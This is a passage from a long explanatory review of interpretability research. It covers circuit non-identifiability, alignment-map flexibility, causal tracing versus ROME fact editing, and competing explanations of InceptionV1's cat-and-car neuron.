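Only {A, B} is right every time. The choice of intervention matters, though, because ablating either node alone changes nothing, as in the bracket model. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments based on such counterfactual comparisons systematically miss causes when several are present and each would be enough to produce the effect alone, which philosophers call overdetermination.

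*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied circuits, not just one, when an experimenter has run only the faithfulness test. It also proves that if at least one candidate answers every test question exactly, adding questions never enlarges the set of candidates that do.

### How far inputs and outputs can separate circuits

The circuits may pass the same tests only because XOR has four inputs. A series of posts that includes *Poking and Editing the Circuits* examined this possibility. The researchers trained a network with two inner layers of two neurons each on XOR, and again found several circuits that gave the correct output for all four inputs. They then compared these circuits with the full network on other inputs.

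Adding small random amounts to the inputs made every circuit sometimes disagree with the network, but the two leading circuits, 34 and 44, remained too close to separate. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1, didn't separate them either.

The outcome also depended on training, which for this first network had included noisy inputs. When the researchers trained another network on clean inputs alone, its circuits differed more from each other, but which circuit did best depended on the test. Circuit 44 coped better with noise than circuit 47 but did worse on distant inputs. Some circuits gave more accurate answers than the network they were supposed to explain. This is probably because clean training fixes the network's behaviour at only four points, so what the network and its circuits do elsewhere is partly an accident of training.

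The researchers next changed the values of individual neurons in the first network. With values that a neuron normally takes, circuit 34 predicted the effects slightly better than circuit 44. Most circuits passed when neurons inside them were set to extreme values, probably because these neurons level off at high and low totals, so this test was uninformative. Extreme values outside the circuits changed the network's output in ways that none of the circuits predicted, so the omitted neurons can affect the answer, although such values may never arise in normal use.

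*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a clearer result, which came from copying activations between runs on different inputs. Several circuits got perfect scores when the researchers tested whether the circuit was enough to restore the answer and whether disrupting it destroyed the answer. Circuit 34 came out ahead only when they tested how far the rest of the network could restore or disrupt the answer. As in the OR example, the deciding evidence was about the neurons that the explanation leaves out.

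This settled which neurons to keep but not which connections between them. Versions of circuit 34 with different connections all scored the same, and some were not simply smaller versions of others. The researchers suspect that tests based on activations cannot narrow the choice further, and plan to study the weights directly.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The second search strategy needs a way to match the steps of an algorithm with activations in a network. Researchers often use causal abstraction, a framework in which an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. They make the match with an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each step.

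1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the map to the activations of one layer.
2. Take the numbers assigned to one step of the algorithm and copy them from the second run into the first.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The score is the share of cases in which the answers agree. Researchers train the map to maximize this share, then measure it on held-out cases. They usually allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of activations. This restriction fits the idea that features are directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

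Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the test is uninformative. Roughly, an unrestricted map can do the algorithm's work itself. If every input leaves a different pattern of activations in a layer, the map can identify the input from the pattern and write down whatever value the algorithm would compute. After the swap, it can choose a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. A perfect match therefore exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, provided that:

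- the possible inputs can in principle be numbered one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some pattern of activations in each layer leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using reversible neural networks as maps. In one task, a small network received four items and had to judge whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. They tested two algorithms, one that first compares both pairs and one that first compares only the first pair. With linear maps, the scores for both algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network was no longer using those comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, the scores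 were close to perfect in every layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80 per cent for the first algorithm.

A third algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too inflexible, since the network did seem to retain the first item. In practice, flexible maps fit some algorithms more easily than others.

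They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing the indirect object. Their algorithm had a single intermediate step, which recorded whether the two names came in the order "Mary and John … Mary gave" or "Mary and John … John gave". Flexible maps matched it almost perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which does not cover networks that fail the task. The maps also succeeded on test cases they were not trained on, so simple memorisation of the training cases cannot explain the scores.

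### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training started. The score with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only at the end. The linear scores therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not.

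But a linear map can find only what the network encodes linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks appear to encode some information nonlinearly. More complex maps may find that information or may just fit noise, and there is no agreed way to tell the difference. The same problem arose earlier with probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network doesn't perform. Researchers proposed checking how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, or favouring probes with short descriptions, but did not settle on one solution.

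Reporting scores at several levels of complexity seems the most useful of these for alignment maps. In the Pythia experiment, maps with one or two layers also reached perfect scores as training advanced, so the simplest map that works is somewhat informative, even though the eight-layer score is not.

But linearity alone is not enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes linear probes that predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, probes on the middle layers did beat those on the random copies. This kind of null baseline would also have shown that the perfect Pythia scores were misleading, since the models with random weights scored at least as well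 as the trained ones.

Restricting the map helps when so many explanations are allowed that some will fit by chance. It would not help in the OR example, which allows only four circuits, because the network really does contain two paths. That example needs more interventions. Even then, an incompatible explanation may score just as high as the first, so a researcher has to test the rivals too.

### Several true descriptions

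Another reply is that explanations need not be unique. A driver and a mechanic can describe the same car differently and both be right. Similarly, the matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks both described real properties of the neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But it argues that there is a fact about which explanation does best once researchers have stated their questions, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error.

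This reply works for some explanations of the hand-built XOR network but not for others. "One input without the other" and "at least one but not both" are equally true descriptions of what the network computes. But the claim that only N1 and N2 produce the output is false, and so is the claim that only N3 and N4 do. Someone who believed the first claim might delete N4 as unused, and the network would then output 1 when both inputs are 1. Someone who only wanted to predict the intact network's outputs could safely use either claim.

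Whether non-identifiability matters therefore depends partly on the aim. Prediction may not require a unique explanation, and control may not either, if all the surviving candidates predict the same result for the planned intervention. Non-identifiability is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network implements, because they need evidence that favours one algorithm over its rivals.

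### From tiny networks to language models

If several circuits in a four-neuron network meet the same criteria, meeting those criteria can't guarantee uniqueness in general. But the number of competing circuits in such a small network is a poor guide to the number in a language model.

One reason is that XOR has only four inputs to test. A circuit that answered at random would get all four right one time in 16, whereas one that chose at random between two names would get 100 sentences right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. However, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them, which is too many to test. Most of these combinations are probably useless, since the indirect-object circuit did much better than random ones, but a carefully selected rival could still do as well.

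The backup heads in GPT-2 are more direct evidence that language models have the same kind of redundancy as the OR network. The flexible-map result also holds in language models, although Sutter and colleagues tested only models of up to 410 million parameters, on one language task with a very simple algorithm.

The same problem arises in large networks, but the remedy is harder to apply there. In the OR example, the experimenter knows there are two paths and therefore which nodes to change. In a large network, a second path may work only on certain inputs, or only after the first is damaged, as with some of GPT-2's backup heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding interventions that would reveal such paths as an open problem.

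## Factual recall: whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Language models can often complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that models store such facts in the feed-forward blocks of their middle layers. They used this explanation to design a method for rewriting single facts, which worked well. In later tests, the method changed the model's answer almost as reliably when applied to layers where, by the same kind of evidence, the fact was not stored. A method can therefore work for reasons other than the explanation that inspired it.

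### Causal tracing on one landmark

Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model on one prompt under three conditions.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher records every internal state, meaning the list of numbers for each token after each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial lists for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
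3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher copies in one state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish.

The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer, and scores each state by how much of the answer it brings back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4.

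Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring a single state at that subject token recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6.

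A further test restored an early state but held the later feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. The early state then lost its effect, so it must have worked through those blocks. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no similar pattern.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks take in the subject's name and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

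### Rewriting a fact with ROME

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first turns a token's list of numbers into neuron activations, and the second turns those activations into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key is the pattern of activations that a subject produces, and a value is an output that contains the subject's properties. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value for one key. For example, it can edit the value for "Space Needle" so that the model places the tower in Paris.

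1. Find the key, k*, by averaging the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. Find a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the matrix so that it gives v* in response to k*:

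new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. For any key k, the edit adds Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk to the output, where (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is a number that measures how much k overlaps with k*. For k* itself, the addition is v* − Wk*, the new value minus the old one. If k has no overlap with k*, the output doesn't change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they compiled for the purpose. The table compares ROME with ordinary training of one layer on the new fact, across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

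| Share of cases in which… | Unedited | Ordinary training | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| the new answer is more probable than the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| the same holds when the prompt is reworded | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| similar subjects keep their old answer | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. The edits work in only one direction. For example, changing the city of the Space Needle does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

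Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing the traced layers with the best layers to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts, which can agree even if tracing doesn't help predict which layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and found that many appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the 4 to 9 range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. If editing works by replacing a stored fact, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts traced to layer 6 than on facts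 traced elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

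Those figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left tracing little variation to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits by their effect on reworded prompts or on similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset or another way of locating facts. They then tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject name, which is the situation causal tracing creates.

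Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information about a fact appears during the computation, which is a different question from where a change to the weights would alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work best on average. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. This resembles the earlier conjecture about the middle layers, but edits succeeded as early as layer 1 and as late as layer 25. They admit it would be surprising if a fact could be stored in any of so many layers, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

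### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a mechanism that could explain why the layer matters so little. They studied patches that change activations along one direction instead of replacing a whole component, and illustrated the mechanism with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

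Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because nothing uses its value. The unit h₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. The table shows the results of running the network on 1 and patching in activations from a run on 5.

| Patched part | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
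| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch must raise the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 and move both units equally, so it adds 2 to each. This gives h₂ a value it never has in normal use, and the output rises to 5. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the input.

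This effect can easily arise in feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 block to carry the position of the names in the indirect-object task. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

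"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the model's output, or when they patched the whole block.

A ROME edit similarly measures one quantity in the block's activations and adds a fixed output in proportion to it. For each edit, Makelov and colleagues calculated the most similar intervention on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the two had very similar effects, and the interventions hardly changed the answer without the disconnected part. An edit could therefore work, whether or not the block had stored the original fact, by detecting the subject in activations that normally don't affect the block's output and adding an output that the block normally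 never produces.

This account fits the results of Hase and colleagues, but it does not show that every ROME edit works this way. The match was closest in layers 20 to 35, whereas edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to reworded prompts best at layer 18. Makelov and colleagues also did not compare the effects on related facts. They point out that activating a dormant pathway is not a flaw in an edit, because edits are supposed to change the model. However, an edit's success does not establish that the layer stored the fact.

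### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied permutation networks.

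Wu and colleagues first argue that a good direction can fail the test for an illusion. In the three-unit network, raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. When they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, because the remaining direction was shorter than before. Restoring its original length gives 5 again, but the same treatment also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The test therefore does not separate the two directions in this network, whether or not the length is restored. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, because describing the hidden units with different axes reverses the two directions' roles. They think it is meaningful in real models, where heads and feed-forward blocks do different kinds of work.

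Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The patch in the indirect-object task changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as having found nothing. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. For facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer and would probably fail on any other fact.

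The last objection is a good reason not to use these directions to locate facts, which Makelov and colleagues also advise against. It weakens their account of editing less, because a ROME edit is also made for a single fact, and they showed that ROME edits resemble one-direction interventions by testing actual edits, not the directions trained for pairs of facts. Researchers still disagree about whether a direction that a patch can exploit reveals how the model normally computes. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real properties of how networks spread information across neurons, while Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that every block containing one takes part in the task.

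### Newer evidence on where models store facts

The original explanation came from GPT models and may not hold for others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families by disabling attention or feed-forward blocks layer by layer. It confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT models, but finds that Qwen-based models depend more on attention in the early layers.

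The layer that causal tracing identifies for a single fact can change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt described its location. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few chosen examples, but they raise doubts about any method that uses tracing to pick a single layer.

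Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the shortest sequence of layers that could process a name and still produce the right answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers. The skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary. In LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent, and most had at least one alternative sequence, usually longer and deeper in the network.

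Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step the answer has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. An edit could make that change through a dormant pathway. However, the evidence from the alternative sequences has a similar weakness, because skipping layers gives the remaining layers inputs they do not normally receive. A sequence that works in the experiment may therefore never operate in the intact model.

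Tracing and editing results sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with causal tracing in both models, so an error in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, this one is across layers, so even LLaDA's high correlation does not show that tracing can choose the best layer for an individual fact.

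### What happens to the old fact

If ROME replaced a stored fact, the old answer should disappear. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) finds that the old answer remained among the model's ten most probable answers in 46 per cent of cases. The paper also tests questions that require two facts. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say that the Space Needle is in France. Edited versions of GPT-J often stopped at the first step, which in this example would mean answering "Paris" when asked for the country. The rate of such errors rose from 3.2 per cent before editing to 55.8 per cent. The paper suggests that an edit adds a strong signal that competes with the old fact and drowns out later steps of reasoning.

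Editing one fact can also change a model's answers about unrelated facts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines prompts that mention an edited fact before a question about something else. If a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, mentioning the tower may lead it to place another landmark there too. The paper attributes such errors to the model's excessive attention to the edited subject.

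*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) proposes that edits work because of this excess attention. Its evidence is a mask that switches off a small part of the edited model. Trained on a few edits, the mask also restored the original answers for facts outside that set. This result would be impossible if each edit had erased its fact, and it suggests that different edits rely on a shared mechanism. The paper also notes that current methods fail to update the many other facts that a change should affect.

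### When an edit supports an explanation

Some researchers still treat successful editing as evidence of where models store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, counts editing studies among the "strong empirical evidence" that feed-forward blocks store them. The blocks may well store facts, and the experiment in which Meng and colleagues held the blocks at corrupted values supports this. But if an edit would have succeeded in most other layers too, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

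Developers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, selects the seven neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. This may work well, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that trying edits at different layers would be a better guide to where to edit.

Understanding a model may help with editing in other ways. According to Barez and colleagues, early methods such as ROME substantially damaged models' general abilities, and newer methods have largely reduced this damage by using findings about how activations represent knowledge. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers, and reports more successful edits and less damage to similar facts than methods based on causal tracing.

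Locating facts at that finer scale may therefore help with editing. To show that the selected neurons store the facts, researchers would need to edit other neurons just as carefully and find that those edits fail.

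## The cat-and-car neuron: one observation explained twice

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) reported that neuron 4e:55, a unit in a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Other researchers took it as a standard example of a network storing unrelated things in one place. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron detects a V shape common to cat faces and cars. The neuron fires for cats and cars under both explanations, but they differ on whether those images share a property that the network uses. If the images that activate a neuron usually share such a property, researchers may be able to build circuit explanations from neurons directly.

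### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article by AISafety.info, gives the older account of the cat-and-car neuron, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. In that account, these had no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and unrelated features had become attached to the same neuron.

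Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a later neuron has a positive weight from 4e:55, cats, cars or both might be evidence for whatever the later neuron detects. *Zoom In* described a similar puzzle elsewhere in InceptionV1, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* recounts it. One neuron seemed to detect only cars, but it was connected to many polysemantic neurons in the next layer, including some that otherwise looked like dog detectors.

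Researchers found such neurons in language models too. Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron when it concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features.

### Superposition in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap. Elhage and others studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress a list of features and then recover it:

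h = Wx

recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, the matrix W maps x to a shorter list h, and b is a set of learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature's direction is a column of W.

Elhage and others had such a network store five features using only two numbers. How many it stored depended on how rare the features were. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, using a positive number for one member of a pair and a negative number for the other. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

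Three features are enough to produce a cat-and-car neuron. Suppose two neurons, whose values can be negative, represent a cat as (0.87, 0.5), a car as (−0.87, 0.5) and a ball as (0, −1). These directions are 120 degrees apart. To check for a cat, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the cat's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. It does the same for the car and the ball.

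| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Ball reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 fires equally for cats and cars, but the network can still distinguish them because neuron 1 responds differently to each. Each reading is exact when only one object is present. With a cat and a car together, both readings fall to half, and with all three objects the values cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement saves a neuron but causes errors when features occur together, so it works well if they rarely do.

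In two dimensions, a third direction always overlaps substantially with at least one of the other two. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, with very little overlap between any two.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) looked for superposition in real language models by training probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. Some neurons cleanly detected one feature. No single neuron captured certain other features, but small combinations of polysemantic neurons did. Superposition predicts this second result. We would also expect it if each neuron detected a broad property that many things share, since a V shape and fur together identify a cat better than either does alone.

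### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues against treating the two ideas as one. Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes neurons fire, and superposition is one hypothesis about why. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If a network has two neurons and only two features, and represents a cat as (0.71, 0.71) and a car as (−0.71, 0.71), the second neuron again fires for both. But the two directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read exactly even when both objects are present, and the network represents no more features than it has neurons.

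Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on what the observer knows. A comment under the same post gives the example of a neuron that tracks entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Someone who had never heard of entropy would notice that the neuron usually fires more when a system gets warmer, but sometimes when two separate gases mix, and would call it polysemantic.

Cammarata lists five reasons why a neuron may have no good explanation yet, according to the long extracts in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz:

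- the tools for examining it are poor;
- the explanations people wrote with those tools are poor;
- the network learned badly because of its architecture or its training data;
- the neuron began with one meaning and branched into related ones;
- the network packed unrelated things together because they rarely collide.

Only the last is superposition. Cammarata had helped to propose it as an explanation and now thinks it was the wrong one for InceptionV1.

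### The V-shape explanation

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, published his essay on 15 October 2026. He presents it as informal and as a working hypothesis. He writes that he had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show. A pointed cat face has a V-shaped outline, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

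The evidence for this reading comes mainly from other images. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, in IBTimes UK, adds V-shaped flames to the list of things that activate it, and *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, on the news site Head Topics, adds the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit the neuron.

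How much these images support the explanation depends on how Cammarata found them. Suppose 4e:55 were a mixture of unrelated features and fired for 1 per cent of object types. If he chose the label first and then tested pool tables, bullet trains and flames, the chance that all three would excite the neuron would be about one in a million. If he instead searched through the many images that excite it and picked those with a V, the same three examples would be much less surprising.

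Inhibition needs similar care. In the two-neuron example, a ball pushed the cat-and-car neuron down to −1 although the network had no concept of roundness. Superposition can therefore explain why one particular round object inhibits a neuron, but it gives no reason to expect that round objects in general will. A V-shape detector might well subtract evidence of curves, so the useful part of this result is the range of round things that inhibit 4e:55.

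On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This is weaker than the original claim that 4e:55 is a V-shape neuron *instead of* a cat-and-car neuron. The difference can be tested with images that show the shape without the object or the object without the shape, because the possible descriptions predict different responses to them.

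| Image | V-shape detector | Cat-and-car detector | V-shape detector that also favours cats and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | Fires | Fires | Fires strongly |
| V-shaped flame | Fires | Silent | Fires weakly |
| Cat with a round face | Silent | Fires | Fires weakly |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The flames and pool tables count against the second description. Separating the first from the third would require comparing pointed cats with round ones and with equally pointed objects that aren't cats. The label must also cover the cat legs in the older account, which may or may not form a V.

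The stricter tests that Olah and colleagues applied to their curve detectors could also test whether this neuron detects a V. If it does, a plain drawing of a V should excite the neuron, the neuron's response should fall as the V opens out, and its incoming weights should combine two slanted edges that meet at a point.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks 4e:55 illustrates a general process, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

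The essay also offers an explanation for why the car neuron feeds dog neurons. Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 contains more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the supposed dog detectors in the next layer are pose detectors of this kind, it makes sense for a car neuron to connect to them.

He also argues from the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and others had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. Ordinary changes to the architecture, which designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. If the original neurons had been polysemantic only because the data contained too many features for the layer, the new ones should have been polysemantic too.

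This is better evidence against superposition than any single relabelled neuron, because it changes one suspected cause and holds others fixed. It depends on judging both versions of the network by the same standard and with the same tools, since Cammarata thinks poor tools made the old layer look worse than it was. The features in the old network could also still have been in superposition. The old architecture may have used the layer's neurons poorly, leaving the network short of space despite its size, in which case the new architecture would have removed the need for superposition.

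Part of the disagreement is about words. Cammarata would describe a neuron's two or three related meanings as grouped, while someone else might call the same neuron polysemantic. But recursive generalization also makes predictions that an arbitrary mixture does not. Snapshots taken during training should show "iy" first, "diy" next and "do it yourself" last. If researchers retrain a network from different random starting points, similar meanings should end up in the same neuron more often than by chance.

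The second prediction needs a control. Elhage and others found that a network loses less by overlapping features that rarely occur together, so superposition is not completely arbitrary either. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear in the same photograph, which might be enough to make them share a neuron repeatedly. A fair comparison would use pairs of features that are equally unlikely to occur together but differ in how much they resemble each other.

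### Three audits and their standards

Cammarata also examined language models. The results look like a large improvement on a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which explained only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In that project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the researchers tested it by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

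| Audit | What the researchers counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half of the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

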